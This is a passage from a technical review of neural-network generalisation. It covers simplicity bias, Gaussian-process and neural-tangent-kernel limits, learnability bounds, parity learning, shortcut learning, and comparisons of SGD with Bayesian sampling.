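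A target with low Lempel-Ziv complexity can still be hard to learn from few examples. With five input bits, the pattern 1001 repeated eight times is simple by this measure, but it never appeared in 10⁸ random draws of the weights. The σ_w = 1 network, trained on 16 of the 32 possible inputs, did not generalise well on this pattern and did worse than guessing on parity. With seven input bits and 100 training examples, it learned both patterns well. Prior probability seems to predict better than complexity how hard a target is to learn from few examples.

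Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks of width 200 on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy. The error on new images rose with σ_w, and deeper networks did worse at large σ_w. They estimated complexity with the critical sample ratio, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had done for photographs. By this measure, random networks with a larger σ_w computed more complex functions of the MNIST images. Replacing 25% or 50% of the training labels with random ones, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the network more biased toward simplicity.

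These trends match those of the small networks, but are weaker evidence because the researchers could not calculate the likelihoods for image data, and so could not predict the trained distributions from the prior.

### The referees' objections

The journal, *Nature Communications*, published the exchange with the referees in a *Peer Review File*. One referee opposed publication throughout, mainly because networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units are far from anything people use in practice. This referee also found the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 too preliminary and suggested that the title mention only the small networks.

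Mingard and colleagues compared their approach to the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnets that physicists use because it keeps the essential behaviour. Their small network can provably compute all 2¹²⁸ functions, and 2⁶⁴ of them fit a training set of 64 examples, so the puzzle of why it does not overfit applies in full. They found similar results for infinitely wide networks. The referee was not persuaded, and they then added the experiment with 128 inputs.

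The reply deals with the objection about network size better than the objection about the data. If the same pattern appears at infinite width, the width of 40 probably did not cause it. But real images are much harder to describe than strings of seven bits, and it is unclear which measure of complexity would show the same cancellation on them.

Another referee accepted the small model but asked whether the question was still open. Very wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, and researchers can already calculate how well a kernel method generalises by using how closely the target matches the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. Mingard and colleagues replied that such calculations give the size of the error without explaining why the kernel and the target match. Explaining the match requires considering all the functions the network could have found but did not, which they do by counting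 2^K functions. After they added a discussion of the kernel results to the paper, the referee recommended publication.

This reply fairly describes what the counting adds. The kernel calculations can be more precise for a particular dataset, while the counting explains why complex functions do not dominate what a flexible learner learns. Neither explains why photographs and digits are simple in the way that suits a network.

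### Shortcuts

A strong preference for simple functions can cause errors when the data contain a simple rule that works less well than a complex one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), before the experiments with σ_w, using datasets in which they controlled the complexity of each feature.

In one of these datasets, each input had 50 coordinates, and each coordinate alone was enough to determine the label. A classifier could separate the classes with one threshold on the simplest coordinate, but needed four on any of the other 49, where the labels alternated across five bands. The trained networks used only the simple coordinate. Scrambling all the others had no effect on their predictions, while scrambling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. The same happened with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one.

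Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. A network that used both the digit and the photograph would be more robust, because changing only one of them would not be enough to make it misclassify the image.

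In both experiments, the simple clue is just as reliable on new inputs from the same source, so relying on it does not raise the generalisation error ε. It did in a third experiment, where Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple coordinate could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex coordinate, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks trained on the complex coordinates alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the noisy simple coordinate was present, they used only that and scored about 95%. An extensive search over training settings did not fix the problem.

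How far these results apply to ordinary data is uncertain. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial datasets, because nobody has a general definition of a "feature" in natural data. Mingard and colleagues regard the findings mainly as second-order effects that do not bear on why networks generalise at all. That seems right for a loss of five percentage points. It is less reassuring for a network given inputs from a new source where the shortcut no longer works, but the definition of ε does not cover that case.

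### Tasks that suit a weaker bias

Teney and colleagues, who had earlier compared the priors of different architectures, looked for practical tasks on which the usual simplicity bias is too strong. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, they learned the activation function from data, representing it as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation, and an outer loop changed the activation to improve the network's accuracy on held-out data. They measured the trained network's complexity by how much its output varied along straight lines between training inputs.

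On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activations barely improved on ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended at a slightly smoother curve, close to an activation already in wide use. These results fit Teney and colleagues' earlier suggestion that researchers had settled on a bias that suits such data.

Other tasks gave different results:

- **Regression.** When the network had to output the digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, the learned activations clearly improved accuracy. More complex functions were more accurate here, which was not so for classification.
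- **Tables.** On 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees. A small change in such data, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learned activations closed the gap, although some of the datasets still favoured simple functions.
- **Arithmetic.** On addition with remainders, networks with learned activations reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks. A single activation learned across 22 such tasks gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

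Arithmetic tasks are hard for ReLU networks because the outputs change too often as the inputs change, as they do for parity. The tasks are not complex in Kolmogorov's sense, since very short programs can compute them.

How much networks relied on shortcuts also depended on the activation function. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, ReLU networks used only the digit and did no better than chance on the photograph alone. One learned activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, but with enough training they still came to rely mostly on the digit.

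These experiments used small, fully connected networks, and each learned activation had the advantage of being fitted to its task. They show that a different bias can help, but not that complexity is the only thing that matters. On a dataset of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations had different accuracies at the same measured complexity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also treats the simplicity bias as more useful for some types of image task than for others.

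### A failure on infrared images

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case in which the data contained more information than usual and the network did worse. The researchers imaged prostate tissue with an infrared microscope that recorded ten bands per pixel, then stained the same tissue with the dyes pathologists normally use and photographed it in colour. They trained a standard convolutional network to detect tumours from one kind of image or the other, and tested it on patients who were not in the training data.

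| Input to the network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour images of stained tissue | 83.9% |
| Infrared images, ten bands | 76.4% |
| Stained images computed from the infrared images | 83.2% |
| Infrared images compressed to three channels, by three methods | 68.5% to 74.3% |

The third row shows that the infrared images contain enough information to do nearly as well as the stained ones, but the network did not learn to use it. When the researchers replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, which removes all shapes and textures, and retrained the network, its test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same treatment lowered test accuracy on the stained images by more than 20 points.

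Oh and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the simplicity bias and the data. The infrared spectrum alone is enough to classify about 83% of the training images correctly, so the network has little left to gain from learning the shapes of cells and glands. In stained tissue, colour alone is a poor guide, so the network has to learn these shapes to fit the training data. In support of this account, they found that the more useful a single infrared band's average value was for diagnosis, the less the network responded to fine detail in images from that band.

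The networks' representations of the infrared images were too simple for the task. The curse of dimensionality does not explain the problem, even though the infrared images had about 502,000 input values and the stained ones about 151,000. Compressing the ten infrared bands to three did not help, and the networks' internal representations of infrared images varied along fewer dimensions than those of stained images, by about 20 to 31 on one estimate.

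Simplicity bias is an inferred explanation for these patterns, and the accuracy figures have 95% confidence intervals of about plus or minus four to seven percentage points. Standard remedies for shortcut learning raised the infrared accuracy to at most 80.4%. Many of them discourage the network from using the simple clue, which in this case is a real sign of disease. Giving the network both the infrared image and the computed stained image raised the accuracy to 84.7%.

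## Infinitely wide networks as kernel methods, and what learned features add

Valle Pérez and colleagues (2018) count Gaussian processes among the learners whose simplicity bias is too weak for high dimensions, yet they calculate a network's strongly biased prior by treating the network as a Gaussian process. Their paper therefore does not fit neatly with the contrast drawn so far, in which networks have a strong simplicity bias and kernel methods lack one.

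The two claims are compatible, because the bias of a Gaussian process depends on its kernel. Mingard and colleagues say that the Gaussian processes and kernels derived from networks have the same built-in Occam's razor as the networks themselves. If they are right, Premise 1 distinguishes some kernels from others, and groups infinitely wide networks with the good kernels. This leaves open what a trained network of ordinary width can do that its kernel counterpart can't.

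### Why a very wide network is a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units. Its output is

z(x) = b + Σⱼ Wⱼ φ(hⱼ(x)),

where hⱼ(x) is the weighted sum that enters unit j, φ is the nonlinear operation, and the sum runs over the N units. Draw every weight independently, with variance σ_w²/N for the Wⱼ and σ_b² for b. Each unit has its own random weights, so z(x) is a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, z(x) becomes Gaussian as N grows. The same argument covers the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its kernel is

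K(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x'))],

where E is the average over the random weights of a single unit.

Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended this result to deep networks. If the inputs to a layer form a Gaussian process, its outputs do too, so one can calculate the kernel layer by layer with the same formula. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved under broad conditions that random deep networks converge to this process as their layers widen.

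For ReLU units, the average has a closed form. Suppose two inputs have the same length and the angle between them is θ. With no thresholds, the correlation between their outputs after one hidden layer is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

Applying the formula repeatedly to two perpendicular inputs, which have nothing in common, gives these figures:

| Hidden layers | Correlation of the outputs | Chance that the two labels agree |
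|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 71% |

A Gaussian kernel with a small λ would leave the chance at 50%. Each added layer makes the network's prior favour constant functions more strongly.

This alone does not make network kernels better than older ones, since a Gaussian kernel with a larger λ also correlates distant inputs. Like the Gaussian kernel, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Both kernels are therefore rotation-invariant, meaning that their values stay the same when all the inputs are rotated together.

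### The neural tangent kernel

The Gaussian process describes a network with random weights, and what a Bayesian learner would conclude using it as a prior. Gradient descent in a very wide network follows a second kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler derived in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

Suppose training reduces the squared error in small steps of size η. Each step moves every weight θₚ in the direction that corrects the outputs at the training inputs. To first order, the output at any other input x then changes by

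Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x') = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x')/∂θₚ).

The kernel Θ measures how much a correction at x' also changes the output at x. If the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, Θ is large, and the network generalises from one input to the other.

In a finite network, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that when the layers become infinitely wide, Θ approaches a fixed kernel at the start and stays constant throughout training. Each hidden unit changes less as the number of units grows, but the small changes together still fit the data. Researchers call this the lazy regime. The training error along an eigenfunction of Θ with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt) with training time t, so the network learns the components with large eigenvalues first. In experiments on handwritten digits and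 on points around a circle, wide networks behaved much as the theory predicts.

Feature learning means that the network's internal representation changes during training. In the lazy regime the kernel does not change, so the network can adapt to its data no more than any other kernel method can. Wide networks can escape this regime. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) states that infinitely wide networks with two layers of weights can capture a richer class of functions than the matching kernel if the training steps are scaled differently. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) also treats lazy and non-lazy infinite networks separately.

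### What a fixed kernel can learn from m examples

A kernel's eigenvalues determine how it divides its attention among functions. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, made this precise with a quantity they call learnability. Take a target whose average square is 1. Its learnability is the average product of the target and the kernel's prediction. For an eigenfunction of the kernel, this number is 0 before any training and rises to 1 when the kernel has learned the function completely. They proved that:

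*If a kernel method fits m examples exactly, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to m.*

Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs. A kernel can therefore become better at some functions only by becoming worse at others, and no kernel is good at all of them. This is a sharper no-free-lunch theorem because it concerns a single set of orthogonal functions instead of an average over every possible target. Simon and colleagues tested it on a toy problem with ten points on a circle and ten orthogonal targets. The learnabilities summed to m exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks trained in the ordinary way.

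They also estimated how the kernel shares out the total. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue μᵢ has learnability

Lᵢ = μᵢ / (μᵢ + κ),

where κ is the number that makes all the learnabilities add up to m. As m grows, κ falls, and the kernel learns functions with smaller and smaller eigenvalues. Unlike the theorem, this formula rests on an approximation, which experiments support.

Suppose a fixed kernel has N eigenfunctions with the same eigenvalue, and all its other eigenvalues are zero. With m training examples, each of the N functions has learnability m/N, and the squared error on a target made from them is 1 − m/N of its starting value. Learning the target takes about N examples even if it is just one of the N functions, because the kernel weights all N equally.

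Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the whole learning curve and tested it on real images. They used the tangent kernel of a small network to separate handwritten zeros from ones, and eights from nines. The eigenvalues were very similar in the two tasks, but more of the target for zeros and ones lay in the leading eigenfunctions, and the error on that task fell faster as the training set grew. The same held for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predicted curves matched the measured ones closely, including an unexpected rise in error with more data when the labels were noisy.

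### The cost of treating all directions alike

A rotation-invariant kernel gives the same eigenvalue to all components of the same degree if the inputs spread evenly over a sphere. A component of degree 1 is a linear function in some direction, while those of higher degree are polynomials with the lower-degree parts removed. The number of independent components grows quickly with the degree. For images of handwritten digits, d = 784, and the counts are:

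| Degree | Independent components at d = 784 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | about 3 × 10⁵ |
| 3 | about 8 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Since these components are tied, the kernel must learn all of them to learn any one. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, turned this into a theorem for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere:

*If m is at most d^(k+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then for large d no rotation-invariant kernel method does better than the best polynomial of degree k.*

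The theorem covers the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth, so adding layers does not help in the lazy regime. For example, the function x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one coordinate, but these kernels can't beat a constant guess on it until the number of examples is close to d³.

For a fixed degree, the amount of data needed grows polynomially in d. Doubling the dimension multiplies it by about four for degree 2 and by about eight for degree 3, which is far slower growth than Stone's exponential rate. The worst smooth functions are much harder to learn because they include components of every degree. Even polynomial growth can require more data than is available in practice. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if digits were spread evenly over a sphere, a fixed rotation-invariant kernel could learn little beyond a linear function of the pixels.

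### Units that adapt to the target

The statistician Andrew Barron showed in 1993 how much a model gains if its units can move. Barron's theorem concerns functions f with a finite value of

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

where f̂ is the Fourier transform, which writes f as a sum of waves with frequencies ω. A function with a small C consists mostly of slow waves. For such functions, there is a network with one hidden layer of N units whose squared error is at most a constant times C²/N. The constant depends on the size of the input region, and the rate 1/N is the same in every dimension.

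Barron also proved that for any N functions chosen in advance, models that combine them have a worst-case squared error over the same class of at least order (C/d)² N^(−2/d). With d = 784, halving this lower bound takes about 10¹¹⁸ times as many functions, whereas doubling the number of adaptive units is enough to halve Barron's upper bound.

The upper bound comes from random sampling. The target is an average over a huge collection of possible units, and a random sample of N of them gives a squared error of order 1/N, however large the collection is. The lower bound uses the same kind of counting as the conservation law for learnability. The number of orthogonal waves below a given frequency grows exponentially with d, and N fixed functions can't account for more than N of them.

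Barron's theorem shows that good units exist, but not that training can find them. It also applies only to a small class of target functions, as Mao and Xu pointed out. The constant C can grow quickly with d, so the theorem does not remove the curse for every function that looks simple.

In 2017, Francis Bach studied learning from data when the target depends on the input only through a few unknown weighted sums of its coordinates. He considered networks with one hidden layer and unlimited units, and penalised the total absolute size of the output weights. These networks adapt to the hidden structure, so the exponent in their error rate depends on the number of weighted sums rather than on d. Penalising the squares of the output weights instead gives a kernel method, which does not adapt. Bach did not find an algorithm that provably reaches the better rate in a reasonable time.

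For simple targets, gradient descent can find the right features. Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) report that gradient descent on a one-unit network learns a single-unit target, σ(w·x), from about d log d examples. At d = 784 that is around 5,000, up to a constant factor. With any number of examples polynomial in d, the error of the corresponding kernel methods stays above some fixed level. The comparison favours the network, which has the same form as the target, but it shows that learning a direction can take far fewer examples than learning every function of the same degree.

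Functions of one weighted sum, g(w·x), are called single-index models, and how hard they are to learn by gradient descent depends on g. A unit's random initial weights are almost perpendicular to w, so its gradient at first points only weakly toward w. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the lowest-degree component of g has degree k, with k at least 3, then gradient descent that uses a new normally distributed example at each step needs roughly d^(k−1) examples. For x₁³ − 3x₁, this is about d², compared with d³ for a fixed kernel.

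Targets with several interacting inputs are easier to learn if their simpler terms help the network find the inputs in the more complex ones. One example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each input is a bit with value 1 or −1. The first term is linear, so gradient descent quickly finds x₁. Once some units respond to x₁, the second term gives them a signal about x₂, and the third term then leads to x₃. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues called this structure the staircase property, which the product x₁x₂x₃ alone lacks. According to the review of earlier work in *Sometimes less is more*, the property is necessary and nearly sufficient for gradient descent to learn functions of a few bits with a network of depth two.

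### Data that reduce the gap

Kernels work much better on images than the counts for a sphere would suggest, since images are far from evenly spread. In their 2020 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues studied a model in which the target depends on only d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs vary more along those directions. If the variance along them is r² times the variance along the rest, a rotation-invariant kernel behaves as if the dimension were

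d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

With d = 784 and d₀ = 28, a kernel method needs on the order of 784² ≈ 610,000 examples to learn the degree-2 part of the target if all directions vary equally. If the relevant directions have 28 times the variance of the others, it needs on the order of 28² ≈ 800. The kernel then already emphasizes the relevant directions, so a network that learns them improves less on the kernel.

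They tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, a two-layer network, its linearised versions and the corresponding kernels had comparable accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of all pictures, in both the training and test sets. The noise hardly affects the information that identifies a shirt or a shoe, but it makes the inputs vary more evenly in all directions. The kernel methods got worse quickly as the noise increased, while the network lost much less accuracy.

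This is good evidence that kernels rely on the data to emphasise the right directions. It also explains why feature learning may show little benefit in a comparison on a standard image set, even though it helps a lot on slightly different data.

### Three bits out of a hundred

Parity functions show that a target with a simple description is not necessarily easy to learn. Suppose an input has 100 random bits, and the label is the parity of three of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three bits, so identifying them takes about 17 bits of information. Each noiseless example rules out about half of the wrong choices. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is about 1 in 7,000, so a learner that checked every choice would need very little data.

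A fixed kernel needs far more. If the bits are coded as 1 and −1, the 161,700 parities are mutually orthogonal, and a rotation-invariant kernel gives them all the same eigenvalue. By Simon and colleagues' theorem, their learnabilities add up to at most m, so each has a learnability of at most m/161,700. The squared error on a target with learnability L is at least (1 − L)² of the error from always predicting zero. This gives the following lower bounds:

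| Training examples | Squared error of a rotation-invariant kernel, at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 88% |
| 50,000 | 48% |
| 110,000 | 10% |

The bound applies equally to the Gaussian kernel, the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide fully connected network, and its tangent kernel. The simplicity bias of these kernels doesn't help here, because they can't encode the assumption that only three unspecified bits matter.

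Gradient descent can change a network's features, but on parity it gets almost no signal about which features to learn. A unit that uses only two of the three relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance, so finding some of the bits does not lower the error. The theory behind this uses statistical queries, which are requests for averages over the data. Any method that learns only through such queries needs exponentially many of them to learn the hardest parities. Gradient descent is close to such a method because each step uses an average over a batch.

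Researchers have since found how closely networks approach this limit, according to the same review in *Sometimes less is more*. Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard networks learn parities of k bits, for small k, in about d^O(k) steps. Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps, but the weights on the right bits grow slowly before the jump, with no visible effect on the error. Itamar Shoshani and Ohad Shamir proved in 2025, with guarantees exponential in k, that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units fail on fixed parities. Han and Ghoshdastidar reported the same year that a single attention head can efficiently find the relevant bits where a comparable fully connected network can't.

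### Noisy parities in trained networks

*Sometimes less is more* (Alasdair Paren, October 2026) compares a small transformer with a three-layer fully connected network on parities of half of the d input bits. For d = 16, there are 12,870 ways to choose the eight bits.

Both networks learned the parity for d = 16 and generalised perfectly from 8,000 training examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. The fully connected network also learned it for d = 22 from 80,000 examples, about 2% of the possible strings. By the same calculation as for three bits, a rotation-invariant kernel with the same data would have a squared error of at least 79% of the starting value, so the trained network must have done something that no such fixed kernel can do.

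The transformer had a different problem. With a fixed budget of 10,000 training steps and d = 18, its accuracy was highest at an intermediate training set size:

| Training examples | Accuracy on the training set | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The transformer memorised small training sets but could not fit large ones in the available time. When Paren let the number of steps grow with the training set, 80,000 examples gave 100% accuracy on both. The additional examples already contained more than enough information, so training speed was the bottleneck. Training on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps also helped.

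Paren then flipped some of the labels at random. The transformer handled this noise better, while the fully connected network often memorised the wrong labels. The fully connected network was better at learning long parities with little noise, and improved more steadily with extra data. Paren attributes both patterns to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison is limited because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. The networks were also small, and the parities involved about half of the bits, so the results do not directly measure how hard it would be to learn a parity of three bits out of a hundred.

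### A fixed prior need not be a fixed kernel

An explanation based on the prior at random weights can allow for feature learning in a network of finite width, because such a network has a richer prior than a Gaussian process, which does not allow for it.

Take a finite network and hold all weights below the last layer fixed. If we draw only the last layer's weights from a normal distribution, the output is exactly a Gaussian process, with the kernel

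K(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x'),

where φⱼ(x) is the output of the jth unit in the last hidden layer. If we now redraw the lower layers, we get a different kernel. The network's prior is therefore a mixture over kernels:

P(f) = ∫ P(f | K) p(K) dK.

After seeing the training set S, a Bayesian learner weights each kernel K in proportion to p(K) P(S | K), so kernels that make the training labels likely gain weight and the others lose it. This is a form of feature learning, although the prior over functions does not change. As N grows, the sum over units converges to its average. In the limit, every draw of the lower layers gives the same kernel, so the data can no longer favor one kernel over another. Lee and colleagues mention a related derivation of the infinite limit that averages over the intermediate layers.

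The three-bit parities show how large the difference can be. Imagine a prior that picks one of the 161,700 parities at random and multiplies it by a normally distributed number. Its covariance between two inputs is the average of 161,700 simple kernels, one for each parity. A Gaussian process with that same averaged covariance is an ordinary kernel method. Both priors have the same mean and the same covariance, but they learn very differently:

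- The mixture identifies the right parity after about 30 examples, because almost certainly only one of its kernels still fits.
- The Gaussian process has an error of 1 − m/161,700, so after 30 examples it has learned almost nothing.

No standard network has such a convenient prior, and exact Bayesian learning would require checking all the kernels. The example shows only that priors with equal covariances can lead to different learning.

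In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated P(S) with the infinite-width Gaussian process, which leaves out the choice among kernels. Their check on ten images of digits could hardly have detected the omission. With ten examples and two possible labels, even a kernel that predicts every label with certainty raises P(S | K) only from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1, so a kernel with prior probability 2⁻¹⁷ would add less than 1% to P(S). With 1,000 examples, the same kernel would account for nearly all of P(S) if the others gave the labels a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The bounds calculated from the Gaussian process may therefore understate what the prior of a finite network can explain, though nobody knows by how much for networks of practical size. Premise 3 covers whether gradient descent chooses features as a Bayesian learner would.

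### Finite networks against infinite ones

Finite networks can learn features, but they have not consistently done better than infinitely wide ones in experiments. Lee and colleagues compared fully connected networks trained by gradient descent with the matching infinite-width Gaussian processes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They treated the class labels as numbers to predict so that the Bayesian calculation would be exact. The trained networks became more accurate as they got wider and closer to the Gaussian process, which typically outperformed them.

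Mingard and colleagues found that their width-40 network matched infinitely wide ones on seven-bit functions, but this is a weak test of feature learning. There are only 128 possible inputs, so the number of examples each network needs can't differ by much.

How well a kernel can replace a network depends on the type of network. Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) note that several studies replaced networks with suitable kernels with little loss of accuracy, but that at least two found a larger gap for convolutional networks. Petrini's thesis suggests a reason. Fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the input, which lowers their error. But they are poor at learning to ignore smooth deformations of an image, such as slightly stretching a dog's outline, and training can make them more sensitive to these deformations. The fixed kernel may then be the better choice,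 because the learned features overfit. Convolutional networks do learn to ignore deformations, and the ones that ignore them best tend to be the most accurate.

An architecture can also build useful structure into a kernel that never changes. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, showed that infinitely wide convolutional networks overcome the curse of dimensionality if the target is local, meaning that it combines functions of small neighbouring parts of the input. The networks adapt to the size of those parts even in the lazy regime. Unlike the kernel of a fully connected network, the convolutional kernel is not rotation-invariant, because it distinguishes neighbouring pixels from distant ones. A large part of what convolutional networks gain on images could therefore come from their architecture, before any feature learning.

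Mingard and colleagues still expect feature learning to explain much of deep networks' lead over other methods on large datasets, but they treat this as a second-order question. That is reasonable for image datasets on which kernels do nearly as well as networks, but not for tasks like learning a single unit or a parity of a few bits, where a fixed kernel with a practical amount of data barely improves on guessing.

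## Whether training picks functions in proportion to the prior

A network's starting weights are drawn from its prior, but training then moves them and could favour functions that are rare under the prior. Premise 3 is that it mostly does not. If so, trained networks inherit the simplicity bias of random ones. Otherwise, something about gradient descent must explain at least part of their generalisation.

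### Two distributions over functions

As before, conditioning the prior on a perfect fit to the training set S gives each function f that fits S the probability P(f)/P(S). This distribution is written P_B(f | S), where B stands for Bayes. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at weights that compute f. It depends on how many starting points lead to f, whereas P_B depends on how many weight settings compute f. Premise 3 is that the two distributions are roughly equal.

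In one special case, training picks functions exactly in proportion to the prior, among those that fit the data perfectly. In this case, only the last layer of a wide network is trained, so the output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the outputs of the last hidden layer. The starting w is drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, and the loss is squared error. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of φ(x₁), …, φ(x_m) to w, where x₁, …, x_m are the training inputs. Training therefore changes only the part of w that lies along these m vectors, until the training outputs are right. Conditioning the prior on a perfect fit gives the same distribution, because the data fix that part of w and the rest keeps its original distribution.

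The two distributions are no longer equal once all layers train. In a very wide network they are still similar, but they differ because gradient descent follows the tangent kernel, while the prior has the kernel of the random network. At ordinary widths training also changes the features, and only experiments can show how far apart the distributions are.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both distributions on two-class tasks. They counted two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a fixed set of test inputs. For P_SGD, they trained 10⁴ to 10⁶ copies of a network, each from new random weights, stopped each copy after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function came up. For P_B, they used the Gaussian process of the infinitely wide network, because randomly drawn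 weights almost never fit a sizeable training set.

The two probabilities agreed well for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. They also agreed when the networks were trained with Adam or another variant of SGD. Among functions that fit the training data, P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of these functions, with low error and low complexity, accounted for most of P_B, and SGD found mostly the same ones.

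The range is so wide that gradient descent could make some functions a thousand times more or less likely than the prior does, and the same small group would still dominate. Within that group, however, a factor of a thousand can considerably change the error of a typical trained network. Mingard and colleagues accordingly call the prior the first-order cause of what SGD finds, but they also measured second-order differences. For example, changing the batch size shifted the probabilities, and changing the learning rate could compensate for the shift.

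The comparison also covers only common functions, because a million training runs will almost certainly miss a function that training finds once in a billion runs. The Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, so it may give an inaccurate prior for a finite network. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences in generalisation between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks.

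### Guess and check

A method called guess and check samples from P_B exactly, by drawing fresh random weights until the network fits S. It uses no gradients, so if the networks it returns generalise well, that must be due to the prior.

On average, the search takes 1/P(S) draws. The order in which candidates come up does not depend on the training data, so guess and check amounts to choosing from a list of about 1/P(S) functions that someone wrote down before seeing S. The guarantee for a fixed list of H functions, ε ≤ [ln H + ln(1/δ)]/m, then gives roughly

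ε ≲ ln(1/P(S)) / m.

Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ln(1/P(S))/ε examples. The dimension d affects this number only if it makes a fit less probable under the prior. The PAC-Bayes bound has the same form, but it limits the average error of all the networks that fit, not the error of the single network that guess and check returns.

P(S) itself shrinks as the training set grows, which makes the formula awkward to use. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, replaced it with p, the probability that random weights compute the target function exactly. The target fits every training set, so P(S) is never below p. For p below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, they proved that:

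*If m is larger than [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ, guess and check returns a network with error below ε.*

For a target with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 1,700 examples are enough when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A companion result shows that with 5,000 examples, it is almost certain that fewer than one in a trillion of the networks that fit the data have an error of 5% or more.

Stone's lower bound still holds, because no prior can give a sizeable probability to more than a few of the bump patterns used to prove it.

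Guess and check needs few examples but too many draws to be feasible. For the target above, it could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ draws, or about 10³⁰. For the 10,000 digits on which Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(S) at about 2⁻²¹⁰⁰, it would take about 10⁶³². Gradient descent is therefore needed to find any solution at all, however it affects which one is found.

### Targets that a narrow network computes

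The bound is useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues showed that p meets this condition when a narrow teacher network computes the target and the student is a wider network of the same depth. Each of the student's weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

Suppose both networks have one hidden layer and no thresholds, with d inputs, k hidden units in the teacher and N in the student. The student computes the teacher's function if k of its units copy the teacher's units and the other N − k have an output weight of zero. The input weights of those other units can then take any value. Copying the teacher fixes kd input weights and k output weights, and silencing the rest fixes N − k more output weights, which makes kd + N weights in total. So

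p ≥ Q^(−(kd + N)).

A student with 1,000 hidden units and d = 784 has 785,000 weights. If the teacher has 5 hidden units, only 4,920 of them must take particular values. With Q = 4, an error of 10% and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 68,000 examples, whereas counting every weight of the student would give nearly 11 million. The number of examples grows at most linearly with the dimension, and doubling d raises it to about 123,000.

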